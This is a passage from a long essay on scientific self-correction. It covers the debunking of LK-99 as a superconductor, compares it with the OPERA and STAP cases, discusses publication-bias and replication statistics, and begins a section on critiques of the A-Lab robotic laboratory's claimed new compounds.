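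Even the result for Pb(1) depended on the method. *Comment on "Origin of correlated isolated flat bands"* (2023) repeats the calculation with a more demanding technique. The half-filled band then splits into a full band and an empty one, separated by a gap, which makes the material an insulator. The US–European group later calculated the bands from the structure it had measured in its own samples. Garisto reports that the group concluded that electrons in the flat bands are stuck to their atoms and cannot hop between them, which they would need to do for superconductivity.

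In the first weeks, only a laboratory at Southeast University in Nanjing reported zero resistance. *Observation of zero resistance above 100 K in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O* (Hou, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reported it at 110 kelvin (−163 °C). Several ceramics were already known to superconduct at that temperature and ordinary pressure, so even a correct result would not have supported the claim that LK-99 superconducts at room temperature.

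The measurement was also doubtful. Hou and colleagues broke their sample into small pieces, some of which seemed to lose their resistance, while others behaved as semiconductors. Above −23 °C the resistance made two large jumps, which the group thought might come from the contacts. Magnetic fields above 7 tesla affected the readings in a way that did not fit a superconductor, and the group saw no clear Meissner effect. The group suggested that only a tiny part of the sample was superconducting. That was possible, but a bad contact explains the differences between pieces at least as well. The instrument could not measure resistances below about 10 millionths of an ohm, and a one-millimetre cube of copper at −163 °C has less than that. A reading of "zero" therefore did not distinguish a superconductor from a good metal.

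### Why the flakes stood on edge

The levitation videos persuaded far more people. On 1 August, a team at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan showed a speck of LK-99, micrometres across, tilting steeply upward over a magnet.

Derrick VanGennep, a former Harvard physicist who had moved to finance, suspected that such pieces were ferromagnetic, or attracted to magnets as iron is. He pressed graphite shavings into a disc, glued iron filings to it and filmed it over a magnet. The disc behaved like the sample in the Korean video, which showed that the effect did not require a superconductor, but LK-99 itself still needed testing.

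At Peking University, Guo, Li and Jia (2023, *Ferromagnetic half levitation of LK-99-like synthetic samples*) placed fragments of their own LK-99 on waxed paper and brought a magnet up from below. Large pieces didn't move, a few small grains shook, and one or two thin flakes stood up on edge. They then measured a piece of each kind and found a weakly ferromagnetic component in all three.

A long, thin ferromagnet tends to line up with a magnetic field, as a compass needle does. The field above the magnet pointed upwards, so it turned the flake upright until gravity balanced the turning force. One edge stayed on the paper because nothing lifted the whole flake. If this explanation was right, the magnet had to be attracting the flake, so Guo and colleagues tested that by moving the magnet sideways under the paper. The flake followed it, still upright, in small jerks as it stuck and slipped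 on the paper.

Measurements of the same flake show why a diamagnetic reading was weak evidence. In a field of 10 oersted, about 20 times the Earth's, the flake seemed to repel the field slightly, as the Korean samples had. After the physicists exposed it to a much stronger field, the reading turned positive. When they rotated the flake by 180 degrees, the reading became negative again. The signal was too small for them to locate its centre reliably. In fields above 1,000 oersted, the range a piece on a strong magnet is exposed to, the attraction was much larger than any repulsion.

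Guo and colleagues could not say which substance in the mixture was ferromagnetic. They suggested that flat bands like those in Griffin's calculation might be responsible, in which case the bands would explain the magnetism rather than superconductivity. Their explanation of the levitation does not depend on the source of the magnetism. *Ferromagnetic and insulating behavior in both half magnetic levitation and non-levitation LK-99* (2023) reports the same properties in pieces that half-levitated and pieces that did not, which supports their explanation.

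### The temperature that a chemist recognised

Ferromagnetism could not explain the drop in resistance at 104.8 °C. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois who specialises in copper sulfide, told Garisto that he was struck by how exact the figure was and that he recognised it.

The explanation starts with the recipe, which supplies far more copper and sulfur than LK-99 can hold. Counting the atoms gives

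5 Pb₂SO₅ + 6 Cu₃P → Pb₉Cu(PO₄)₆O + 17 Cu + 5 S + Pb

For each unit of LK-99, the synthesis leaves 17 copper atoms and 5 sulfur atoms over. According to the six-author preprint, the sulfur evaporated, but the last heating takes place in a sealed tube, where the sulfur can react with hot copper. If all five sulfur atoms react, they combine with ten copper atoms to form five units of copper sulfide (Cu₂S), which make up about a fifth of the product by weight. The Korean team had reported finding some copper sulfide in its sample.

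Copper sulfide changes its structure at about 104 °C. Above that temperature its copper ions move easily through the crystal, and below it they settle into an ordered arrangement. The resistivity of copper sulfide that has been exposed to air falls sharply as the material cools past this temperature. Jain said he was "almost in disbelief" that the Korean team had missed this.

Jain explained the connection in a preprint, but the first laboratory test to appear came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences on 8 August, in Zhu, Wu and colleagues' *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu2S* (2023). The team bought pure copper sulfide powder, pressed it into a pellet and measured it alongside two batches of LK-99 that contained different amounts of the impurity.

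| Material | Change in resistivity on cooling | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| LK-99 in the six-author preprint | Falls about tenfold | 104.8 °C |
| Pure copper sulfide | Falls about 2,300-fold, from 13.7 to 0.006 ohm-centimetres | 112 to 108 °C |
| LK-99 with about 70% copper sulfide | Falls sharply | About 97 °C |
| LK-99 with about 5% copper sulfide | Jumps | About 97 °C |

None of the three new samples reached zero resistance. Zhu and colleagues roughly estimated the 70% from the strength of the X-ray signals. The recipe doesn't contain enough sulfur for a whole batch to reach that level, although a fragment could.

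The temperatures in the table differ slightly, as expected, because the point at which copper sulfide changes structure depends on its exact composition and on whether it is being warmed or cooled. In pure copper sulfide, the change happened about 13 degrees higher during warming than during cooling. This gap, called hysteresis, arises because copper sulfide can keep its old structure for a while after passing the temperature of change, just as water can stay liquid a little below its freezing point. The onset of superconductivity normally shows no such lag, so Zhu and colleagues could use hysteresis to distinguish it from a structural change in copper sulfide. Both of their LK-99 batches showed hysteresis, and they recommended that the Korean team measure its own samples during both warming and cooling, which would have taken an afternoon.

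Copper sulfide can probably also account for the Korean team's current–voltage measurements. When the team raised the current through a sample, the voltage jumped at a certain point, as it does when a strong current destroys superconductivity. But current also heats a sample, and once the copper sulfide warms past its transition, the resistance rises suddenly and the voltage with it. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* lists these jumps among the five main pieces of evidence for the claim, along with the drop in resistance, the levitation and two magnetic measurements. It attributes the anomalies to copper sulfide because they appeared in pure copper sulfide and in LK-99 that contained it, but not in LK-99 without it.

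One group rejected superconductivity but doubted that the small amount of copper sulfide in its sample could explain everything. *Electromagnetic properties of copper doped lead apatite Pb9Cu(PO4)6O* (2023) describes the sample, which contained only about 1.5% copper sulfide but still showed a change in resistance near 107 °C. This doubt is reasonable for the size of the signal, because a small impurity affects the current strongly only if its grains form a connected path. But the change showed pronounced hysteresis and occurred at the right temperature for copper sulfide, so the data fit the copper sulfide explanation fairly well.

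### Crystals without sulfur

The remaining uncertainty was about LK-99 itself, because every group so far had measured a mixture. *Single crystal synthesis, structure, and magnetism of Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O* (Puphal, Akbar and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart made the compound from lead oxide, copper oxide and a phosphate. None of these ingredients contained sulfur, so copper sulfide could not form.

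They pressed the powder into rods and used four lamps to melt a narrow zone between two rods. As the rods moved past the lamps at about a millimetre per hour, the melt solidified into crystals. The melt touched no container, which avoided another source of impurities.

The crystals were transparent and purplish brown. Transparency suggests an insulator, but a few superconductors are transparent, so the group tried to measure the resistance anyway and found it was more than several million ohms. The volume susceptibility was about −0.000145, similar to that of bismuth and nearly 7,000 times weaker than a superconductor's. The group saw no transition to superconductivity between −271 and 527 °C. It found a trace of ferromagnetism, perhaps from clusters of copper atoms, but it could not rule out tiny amounts of iron as the cause.

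X-ray measurements showed that the Stuttgart crystals had an average of about one copper atom per unit, the amount the Korean team had specified. A defender of the claim could object that these were not the Korean samples, that their copper was unevenly distributed, and that superconductivity might need a particular arrangement of copper or some impurity. But if the superconductor were an impurity, the formula in the preprints would be wrong.

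By mid-August, laboratories had produced the false signal with copper sulfide alone and had found no such signal in LK-99 made without sulfur. A third approach was to remove the impurity from a finished sample. *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* reports that washing out the copper sulfide with ammonia left a diamagnetic semiconductor. OPERA's physicists had done something similar when they tightened the connector and the delay disappeared.

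### What the online attention was worth

The preprints drew wide attention on social media within a week. Amateurs and scientists kept public lists of replication attempts, and an engineer at Varda, an American space company, posted daily updates under the title "Meissner Effect or Bust". Only a few of his fragments responded to a magnet, and analysis found iron and copper sulfide in the material.

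The attention LK-99 received drew in people who would not normally have read a preprint about superconductors, including VanGennep, who worked in finance, and Jain, a chemist with a different speciality. The attention also made laboratories hurry. Guo's team thanks a colleague for sending five grams of lead sulfate so they could make their samples in time. An attempt took days and cost little, so interested laboratories soon produced measurements.

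Public replication also spread false positives. Garisto reports that unverified levitation videos multiplied on social media, although none of the researchers who first tried to replicate LK-99 had seen any. Many of the clips were fakes. Shares in some Korean and Chinese technology companies rose and then fell back on 8 August. On a prediction market, where people bet on future events, the odds of a successful replication reportedly stood at 60% briefly after the Huazhong video.

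Even honest videos were misleading, because people filmed the pieces that stood up and hardly anybody filmed the ones that lay still. Guo and colleagues found one or two standing flakes among many fragments that did nothing. With hundreds of people searching through crushed ceramic, some would find such a flake, so more attempts produced more apparent successes even though the success rate per fragment was tiny.

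The public attention probably did more good than harm, because the false positives were as easy to test as the original claim. The Huazhong video had a well-supported explanation six days after it appeared. But the decisive work came from only a few laboratories that could grow crystals and measure weak magnetism, and from a chemist who recognized the temperature at which LK-99's resistance dropped as that of a known phase transition in copper sulfide, an impurity in the samples.

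### Missing samples and later claims

Testing the original samples would have been the most direct check. The Korean Society of Superconductivity and Cryogenics set up a verification committee on 2 August, led by Changyoung Kim of Seoul National University, and asked for a sample the next day. Lee's company replied that it would provide one only after the journal *APL Materials* had finished reviewing its paper. The committee had to rely on LK-99 made by other laboratories, and in December it concluded that there was no evidence of superconductivity. The LK-99 paper that *APL Materials* later published was the one about the Stuttgart crystals, not the company's.

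Michael Fuhrer, a physicist at Monash University in Melbourne, told Garisto that only the team's own samples could provide further confirmation, and that "the burden's on them to convince everybody else". Withholding the samples made the claim impossible to confirm while other researchers were explaining the evidence without superconductivity. It did not prove that the team had anything to hide, since companies often protect a material they hope to patent.

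In March 2024, the team presented PCPOSOS, the sulfur-containing relative of LK-99. Other groups, mostly in China, also reported hints of superconductivity in modified versions. One found that, below −23 °C, a sample absorbed microwaves in a way that resembled a superconductor. Another cooled samples with and without a magnetic field and obtained different magnetisation curves, which it interpreted as a possible Meissner effect at room temperature.

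Superconductors produce such a split between the curves, but so do ferromagnets and spin glasses. In a spin glass, the tiny magnets inside a material freeze in random directions when it gets cold. *Glassy magnetic freezing of interacting clusters in LK-99-family materials* (2026) confirms that magnetic anomalies of this kind are reproducible at low temperatures and traces them mainly to covellite (CuS), a different copper sulfide that was present in every sample. The researchers also measured a pellet of commercial covellite that contained no LK-99, and concluded that the anomalies came from frozen clusters of magnetic atoms, not superconductivity.

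That study explains only the low-temperature signals and does not rule out superconductivity in some other material in the family. But more than three years after the first preprints, no independent laboratory appears to have confirmed superconductivity in LK-99 or PCPOSOS.

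## Which conditions made correction fast

Critics of the OPERA, STAP and LK-99 claims had good reasons for doubt and much to gain from testing the claims, but they could check very different things. Anyone with a furnace could make LK-99, and biologists could examine the STAP team's images and sequence data, but nobody outside OPERA could inspect the back of its master clock. The condition that did most to correct the claim therefore differed in each case.

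### Seven conditions in three cases

| Condition | OPERA | STAP | LK-99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap outside attempt | No; only three neighbouring detectors could time the same beam | Partly; the acid bath took about a week, but chimeras needed specialists | Yes; a few days and perhaps $100 of chemicals |
| Released data or detailed methods | Detailed methods, but no outside access to the hardware | Images and poorly labelled sequence data; the protocol left out ATP | A full recipe, but no samples |
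| Checks by the claimants | Missed the fault before the announcement but found it afterwards | Failed before publication; a co-author's tests helped afterwards | Weak; the team did not rule out a known impurity |
| Public scrutiny | Intense | Intense | Intense |
| Low prior probability | Extremely low; the claim contradicted relativity | Low, but no law of nature excluded it | Low, because earlier claims had failed |
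| Sharp yes-or-no prediction | Yes; a 60 ns lead and millions of electron–positron pairs | Partly; chimeras were clear evidence, a green glow was not | Yes for a pure sample, less so for a mixture |
| Rewards for refuting | High | Moderate; many laboratories wanted the method to work | High; a quick preprint could attract worldwide attention |

Physicists corrected the OPERA result quickly even though replicating it was expensive. An independent test needed a neutrino beam and a precisely timed detector hundreds of kilometres from its source. Luckily, physicists had already built three suitable detectors near OPERA for other purposes. Without them, the next independent test would probably have come from MINOS in the United States, whose full analysis appeared in 2015.

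OPERA's result was corrected quickly mainly because the collaboration checked its own equipment. Outsiders had strong evidence against the result within a month, but only OPERA's members could find the badly seated fibre connector that was delaying the clock signal. If they had never measured that fibre again, the ICARUS timing result of March 2012 would have left two experiments in conflict. The measurements in May would probably still have settled the question against OPERA, but they would not have revealed the cause.

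Claimants rarely correct themselves like this. In *A self-correcting fallacy*, a comment on a study of psychologists, Rohrer (2021) writes that correcting one's own published work is infrequent and difficult, and that researchers believe it harms their reputation. OPERA's members had an unusual incentive to correct themselves, since neighbouring experiments might soon expose any error.

The STAP team's internal checks failed before publication. Obokata prepared the cells and Wakayama injected them, but nobody verified the whole process from mouse to stem-cell line. The strain comparison Wakayama made in March 2014 might have stopped the papers if he had made it before submission.

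Released material was decisive in correcting the STAP claims. Readers found faults in the published images within about two weeks, which destroyed trust in the papers. Other biologists later used deposited RNA data and stored cells to identify the cell lines. Poor labelling delayed this reanalysis, and Peter Park told Harvard Medical School that journals should at least enforce proper annotation and prompt deposit of data. He called this "an easily attainable safeguard", which seems right, although it would not have prevented the original mistake.

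The LK-99 claim was corrected quickly mainly because the material was cheap to make, so many laboratories could try. It also helped that their samples differed. Some batches contained a lot of copper sulfide, some a little and the Stuttgart crystals none, so physicists could see that the drop in resistance depended on this impurity. A single laboratory repeating one recipe perfectly might have reproduced the artefact every time. Other laboratories did not have the original samples, and the claimants had not checked their results thoroughly.

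All three claims had, to some degree, public scrutiny, low prior probability and rewards for refuting them. These factors may explain why LK-99 and OPERA were both corrected quickly, but they don't explain much of the difference between LK-99's 33 days and OPERA's 259. Ioannidis (2012), in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, notes that refutations are attractive to publish when the original claim is famous and the test is quick and easy. LK-99 met both conditions. OPERA's claim was famous but hard to test, so most of the early criticism came from theorists.

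Experts considered the claims improbable from the start, so they did not accept them while the tests were under way. Strassler could not recall talking to any serious scientist who thought OPERA's result was likely to be correct. Physicists disbelieved the result from the first day, but disbelief alone could not locate the fault, and OPERA did not look at the connector until December.

Sharp predictions made the negative results easier to interpret. No plausible statistical argument could explain away the absence of electron–positron pairs in ICARUS. In much of social science, by contrast, a claim predicts only a modest difference between averages. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) notes that researchers there have no single definition of a successful replication, and that the success rate they report depends heavily on which definition they choose.

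### What failed replications can prove

Failed replications made STAP and LK-99 less believable, but finding what had produced the original results settled both cases more firmly. A defender can always suggest that everyone who failed to replicate a result missed the same step.

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10%, and a competent laboratory would reproduce a true effect 80% of the time. If the claim is true, each attempt has a 20% chance of failing, so three independent attempts all fail with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. If the claim is false, assume that all three certainly fail. The probability that the claim is true after three failures is then

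(0.1 × 0.008) ÷ (0.1 × 0.008 + 0.9 × 1) = about 0.09%

The published method might omit something essential, in which case every laboratory would fail even if the effect were real. If the chance of such an omission is 30%, the probability of three failures for a true claim rises from 0.008 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.008 = 0.3056. The same calculation then gives a probability of about 3.3% that the claim is true after three failures, 37 times the earlier figure.

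| Failed attempts (illustrative) | Chance the claim is true, no missing step | Chance the claim is true, 30% risk of a missing step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 0.44% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 3.3% |
| 10 | About 1 in 90 million | 3.2% |

In the right-hand column, the first failure accounts for most of the drop in probability, and the last seven barely change it. Even a thousand failures would leave the probability at 3.2%, because they cannot distinguish a false claim from a true one whose instructions omit a step. The laboratories are independent of one another, but they all rely on the same instructions.

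The published STAP protocol left out ATP, so a defender could blame that omission no matter how many laboratories failed to reproduce the result. Letting Obokata repeat the experiment herself answered this objection, because she was the person least likely to be missing a step.

A diagnosis avoids this difficulty by testing what happened in the original experiment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that investigators find evidence that is 100 times more likely if the original result was an artefact than if it was genuine. The probability that the result was genuine then falls from 3.3% to about 0.03%, which is lower than any number of failed replications could take it. The DNA match between the STAP lines and stored embryonic stem cells was evidence of this kind, as were the cosmic-ray timings for OPERA and the tests of pure copper sulfide for LK-99.

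But explaining how an erroneous result arose only removes that result as evidence for the claim. Identifying the STAP cell lines left the idea that stress can reprogramme a cell about as plausible as it had been before the papers. The failed replications then counted against the idea itself, so correcting the STAP claim required both kinds of evidence.

Successful replications are weak evidence if they share a fault. Repeating OPERA's short-bunch run a hundred times with the same faulty clock would have added little. AI systems that check each other's work can also share a fault.

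### How false claims become accepted facts

A false finding does limited damage if everyone ignores it. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* argues that the more important step is canonization, when a field accepts a finding as knowledge and others start to build on it. It gives the example of erroneous claims about the role of stress in causing ulcers.

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models this process mathematically. Researchers test a claim repeatedly, but readers see only the published results. After each publication, readers update their belief using the odds rule, mistakenly assuming that every result was published. Testing stops when belief is high enough for the community to accept the claim as fact (for example, 99.9%) or low enough to reject it (for example, 0.1%).

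The model has two error rates. A test of a false claim comes out positive with probability α, and a test of a true claim comes out negative with probability β. The main parameter is the publication rate of negative results compared with positive ones, here called ρ. If ρ is 0.1, a negative result is one-tenth as likely to appear as a positive one. For a false claim, the share of published tests that support it is

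α ÷ (α + (1 − α) × ρ)

One example in the paper uses α = 0.2, β = 0.4, ρ = 0.1 and a starting belief of 10%. With these values, each positive publication triples readers' odds that the claim is true (0.6 ÷ 0.2), and each negative one halves them (0.4 ÷ 0.8).

Suppose laboratories run 25 tests of a false claim, and nobody commits fraud or makes an unusual mistake. With average luck, five tests come out positive and 20 negative. If all five positive results are published but only two of the negative ones are, five of the seven papers support the claim. Readers who gave the claim a 10% chance of being true would then give it 87%. If they had seen all 25 results, they would put the chance at about 1 in 39,000.

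The main result is that when ρ is below a threshold, each new publication on average increases belief in a false claim. From the model's formulas, the threshold in this example is about 40%, and better tests lower it. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.4, Nissen and colleagues find that a false claim is still likely to be accepted as fact unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones.

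Actual publication rates can be lower than that. The paper cites an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of the 38 positive trials, 37 were published as positive, but only three of the 24 negative trials were published as negative. Another five negative trials were published with their results presented as positive.

Demanding stronger evidence before accepting a claim does not necessarily help. Below the threshold, belief moves in the wrong direction, and a stricter standard only lets it move further. The starting belief makes little difference to the final verdict unless the tests are poor and the standard is weak. Flexible analysis makes things worse. If researchers report a false-positive rate of 5% but their methods produce 25%, false claims can be accepted as facts even when every negative result is published. True claims are almost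 always accepted as facts in the model, so publishing more negative results carries little risk.

Nissen and colleagues also consider a more hopeful version, in which negative results become easier to publish as belief in the claim rises, because they are then more surprising. This considerably reduces the number of false claims accepted as fact. In evolutionary ecology, for example, early papers on a proposed link between bodily symmetry and mating success all reported strong associations, and negative findings appeared once the idea was established.

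Researchers could publish negative results on OPERA, STAP and LK-99 before belief in the claims rose. ICARUS reported within a month that the expected electron–positron pairs were missing, Paul Knoepfler collected failed STAP attempts on his blog, and two laboratories posted unsuccessful LK-99 tests nine days after the preprints. The claims were famous enough to make negative results worth publishing, and preprints and blogs let researchers publish them immediately. In the model's terms, ρ was probably close to one, well above the danger zone.

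The model treats each test's error as independent of the others. It therefore leaves out what made OPERA and STAP difficult, which was the possibility of errors shared across tests, from a common clock or a missing instruction. Publishing every result protects a field against selective reporting but not against a fault that affects all the results.

### Cases chosen because they ended quickly

These three cases are easy to compare because they ended quickly, but comparing only quick corrections leaves out any claims that met the same scrutiny and doubt and still survived for decades. The cases can therefore show how each condition helped, but not how often it is enough for a fast correction.

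Two slower corrections suggest that attention alone does not make correction fast. In the 1960s Soviet scientists reported a dense, syrupy form of water, later called polywater, which formed in very thin quartz tubes. Chemists had only minute samples to analyse, and although tests around 1970 pointed to impurities, the claim's main advocate, Boris Deryagin, did not concede until 1973. A claim about heart stem cells lasted longer. From 2001 a group led by Piero Anversa reported that stem cells carrying a protein called c-kit could rebuild heart muscle. Other laboratories reported failures in 2004, but supporters could blame differences in technique, and the work went on to trials in patients. In 2014 researchers who had genetically marked c-kit cells in mouse hearts found that they very rarely became muscle, and in 2018 Harvard and its affiliated hospital called for the retraction of 31 papers.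 Both claims were famous and attracted critics, but polywater was hard to analyse, and the c-kit claims had no single, cheap test that their defenders accepted.

### How long retraction takes, and how rare replication is

Retraction usually takes years. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) reports a mean delay of 918 days for 15,461 retracted articles published between 2012 and 2021, about six times as long as STAP's 154. The true average is probably higher, because the data end in 2024 and the most recent articles had only a few years to be retracted.

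*Retractions in Rheumatology* reports a median time to retraction of 18 months, with 31% of articles taking more than three years. Retractions for misconduct took longer (18 months) than those for data errors (13 months). The delay has hardly changed since 2000, even though the number of retractions has risen steeply.

Average retraction delays hide large differences between publishers. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) analyses 46,087 retractions and finds that the median delay ranges from weeks at some publishers to years at others. A short delay doesn't always mean that readers found the error quickly. Publishers sometimes retract papers in batches, and *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) leaves out such batches, including one of more than 1,200 conference abstracts.

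All these figures leave out false papers that nobody has retracted, so they make correction look faster than it is. They also don't measure when specialists stopped believing a claim.

Replication is rarer still, at least in published psychology research, where it has been counted most carefully. *The Prevalence of Replications in Psychology* covers 84,834 empirical articles published in 100 leading journals between 2010 and 2021. Only 169, or about one in 500, were direct replications, which repeat the original method as closely as possible. Journals with a policy of considering replications were about eight times as likely to publish them, so editors can apparently change the rate.

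An earlier count, *Replications in Psychology Research*, found that about 1.6% of publications since 1900 used the word "replication". In a sample of 500 of these, 68% reported a replication, so the overall rate was roughly 1%. The exact figure is uncertain because, as *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* points out, even a thorough database search can miss replications. Any it misses will also be hard to find for someone deciding whether to trust the original study.

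When researchers do repeat published work in bulk, the results are mixed. *The Quantification of Replicability* summarises three large projects:

| Project | What it repeated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 100 studies | 36% of replications statistically significant, compared with 97% of the originals |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | 97 positive and 15 null effects | 40% of positive and 80% of null effects replicated |
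| Social and behavioural sciences, 2026 | 274 claims from 164 papers | 151 (55.1%) significant in the original direction |

These percentages do not mean that the remaining claims were false. *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) argues that a rate of 36% could come from a healthy field of small, noisy studies or from one full of false positives. Without knowing how many of the tested effects were real, nobody can say what rate to expect. The argument is sound, but it does little to help a reader decide whether to rely on a particular result.

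A failed replication also doesn't necessarily change what scientists cite. In *When Does Science Self-Correct?*, von Hippel (2023) argues that influential social-science findings keep their influence after they fail to replicate, and that almost nobody notices the replication. He thinks chemistry and physics, by contrast, do correct themselves.

### Does science correct itself?

Ioannidis says that self-correction does not happen by default. He sorts published discoveries by whether they are true, whether anyone has tried to replicate them, and whether the replication got the right result. A false discovery that nobody tests is an "unchallenged fallacy". If a replication wrongly supports it, it becomes a "perpetuated fallacy". OPERA's claim briefly fitted this second category after the short-bunch run.

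Ioannidis estimates that unchallenged fallacies make up about 53% of claimed discoveries in psychology, using assumptions from other researchers. If 100 of every 1,000 ideas tested are true and studies detect 35% of true effects, they produce 35 true discoveries. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the other 900 ideas produce 45 false ones. So 45 of 80 discoveries, or 56%, are false, and hardly any of them ever face a replication. Ioannidis calls the estimate indicative and gives a range of 30% to 95%, so it shows how bad the situation could be more than its actual state.

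Ioannidis calls it a very weak argument that science must be correcting itself because computers and aircraft keep improving. The number of correct results can grow while the number of wrong ones grows faster, so visible successes don't show what proportion of results are correct.

For *Self-correction in science* (2021), Peterson and Panofsky interviewed 60 scientists who review submissions for the journal *Science*. Few had ever repeated an experiment just to check whether its result was true, but they often repeated parts of one because they wanted to use the result. If that failed, they usually dropped it and told colleagues privately instead of publishing. Peterson and Panofsky call this "organic" self-correction, in contrast to the formal kind that ends in a published correction or retraction.

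Trying to use a result is a good test of it in fields where equipment and methods are standard. A condensed-matter physicist said that another group should be able to repeat any result within six months. In cell biology or immunology, a failed attempt may only mean that the new laboratory lacks a skill or that its mice are different. An endocrinologist said that about half the findings he tried did not work robustly enough to be worth pursuing, but he would not call them false because he had not put in enough effort to know.

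The distinction helps explain why the corrections of STAP and LK-99 went differently. Many biologists tried the acid bath because they wanted the cells, and their failures were hard to interpret. Solid-state physicists could measure LK-99's resistance and magnetism with standard equipment. But researchers in LK-99's field can still make excuses for failed replications. A materials scientist complained to Peterson and Panofsky about colleagues who report extraordinary properties and, when nobody can reproduce them, say they had "the magic batch".

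Organic correction takes little effort and spares scientists public quarrels. A parasitologist who tested a suspicious paper directly spent two years getting the result into print, and the journal neither corrected nor retracted the original. He said he probably would not do it that way again. But organic correction has a serious weakness, because private knowledge reaches only people with the right contacts. A student, a doctor or a researcher in another field sees the original paper without a warning. Peterson and Panofsky concede that relying on private communication is a problem as science becomes more global and fragmented.

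Vazire and Holcombe (2021) ask how outsiders can tell whether a field corrects itself. They consider peer review and institutional committees inadequate, and propose looking for observable signs of transparency and critical appraisal. Unlike studying famous corrections, this approach doesn't require anyone to know in advance which findings are false. STAP shows why both signs matter, because the authors had deposited sequence data that could expose the problem, but for months nobody published an analysis of it.

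The philosopher Felipe Romero puts more weight on incentives. He proposes dividing scientists into discovery researchers, who look for new findings, and confirmation researchers, who test them and whose careers do not depend on getting positive results. Confirmation researchers could then test ordinary claims that are not famous enough to attract volunteers. But Peterson and Panofsky's work suggests that people who repeat an experiment only to test it may lack the motivation to make it work, or may even prefer it to fail, in which case their failures would persuade nobody. The STAP case suggests a partial answer to this objection, because the most convincing failures came from Niwa, a co-author of the papers, and from Obokata herself, who both had strong reasons to want the cells to appear.

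## Results produced by AI systems that were corrected quickly

Outsiders have found faults in prominent results of AI-run research, in which AI systems choose, carry out or write up most of the steps. Four well-documented cases from between November 2023 and February 2026 concern a robotic laboratory's new compounds, a start-up's faster computer code and two sets of mathematical results from OpenAI. Critics took between a day and six weeks to explain what was wrong, much less time than it took to diagnose the OPERA or STAP results.

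### A robotic laboratory and its 41 compounds

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California makes inorganic powders with little human help. Robots mix and heat the ingredients, then record the product's X-ray diffraction pattern. Software compares the measured pattern with the one expected for the target compound. If the target makes up less than half of the product by weight, the software changes the recipe and the robots try again.

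Szymanski, Rendy and Fei, with colleagues from Berkeley and Google DeepMind, published the first results in *Nature* on 29 November 2023, in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. The paper reported that the laboratory had attempted 58 compounds in 17 days and made 41 of them, a success rate of 71%. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of known and computer-predicted materials. The team counted a target as new if it was missing from the main catalogue of known crystals, which has about 200,000 entries.

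Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon wrote on X that the paper had "very serious problems". Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, then suggested that they do a fuller analysis together, according to Chemistry World. They and five colleagues posted *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis* (2024) as a preprint on 8 January, day 40. The journal version, by Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), followed on 7 March. It concluded that none of the A-Lab's products had been new when the A-Lab paper came out.

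Leeman and colleagues reanalysed the published data without repeating the experiments. They used software to trace the curves in the paper's supplementary plots and convert them into numbers. The software had trouble with the green dots that marked the measurements, so they rebuilt each measured curve by adding the fitted curve to the plotted difference between fit and measurement. They then refitted the data in the program the A-Lab team had used. They admit that recovering the data from plots lost some quality, and they do not call their own fits definitive.

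Leeman and colleagues' main objection is that they think two-thirds of the claimed successes were compounds already known in a disordered form. In a disordered crystal of this kind, two kinds of metal atom share one set of positions at random. In an ordered version of the same crystal, each kind has its own positions. Ordered crystals are much easier to calculate, and the Materials Project contains no disordered ones of this kind. A compound that chemists have known for decades in its disordered form can therefore appear in the database as an ordered compound that nobody has made.

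One example is Mg₃NiO₄, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen. The predicted, ordered version should produce an extra peak in the diffraction pattern at about 21.1 degrees, but the A-Lab's pattern has no such peak. It looks like an ordinary blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, in which the two metals mix freely. The width of the crystal's repeating unit supports this reading. It is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in a blend it varies roughly in proportion to the composition. The A-Lab's structure had a width of 4.203, which gives

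share of nickel = (4.214 − 4.203) ÷ (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 26%

Nickel makes up 25% of the metal atoms in Mg₃NiO₄. The robots had therefore combined the right ingredients in the right proportions, but there was no evidence that the atoms had the arrangement that would have made the product new.

X-rays can sometimes hardly detect how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. Five of the claimed compounds contained lead, antimony and a third metal. When the third metal was tin, for instance, ordered and disordered crystals would give nearly identical patterns, because tin scatters X-rays almost exactly as antimony does. Chemists had described disordered versions of these compounds in the 1980s.

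Leeman and colleagues sorted the problems into four types. The table covers the 36 compounds that the A-Lab team classed as full successes, including two that needed human help. The team had classed another seven as partial successes.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
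| No evidence of the ordering that would distinguish the product from a known compound | 24 |
| The catalogue of known crystals already listed the compound | 3 |

Many compounds had more than one of the four problems, and only one had none. The software had looked for signs of the target compound without checking whether known compounds explained the pattern better. The novelty check relied on a database without disordered crystals, so it could not detect when a predicted compound was the ordered version of a known disordered one.

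Gerbrand Ceder, one of the laboratory's leaders, replied to Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023. He conceded a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that he also offered new evidence that the products had the right ingredients. That doesn't answer the main objection, because the ordered and disordered versions of a compound have the same ingredients.

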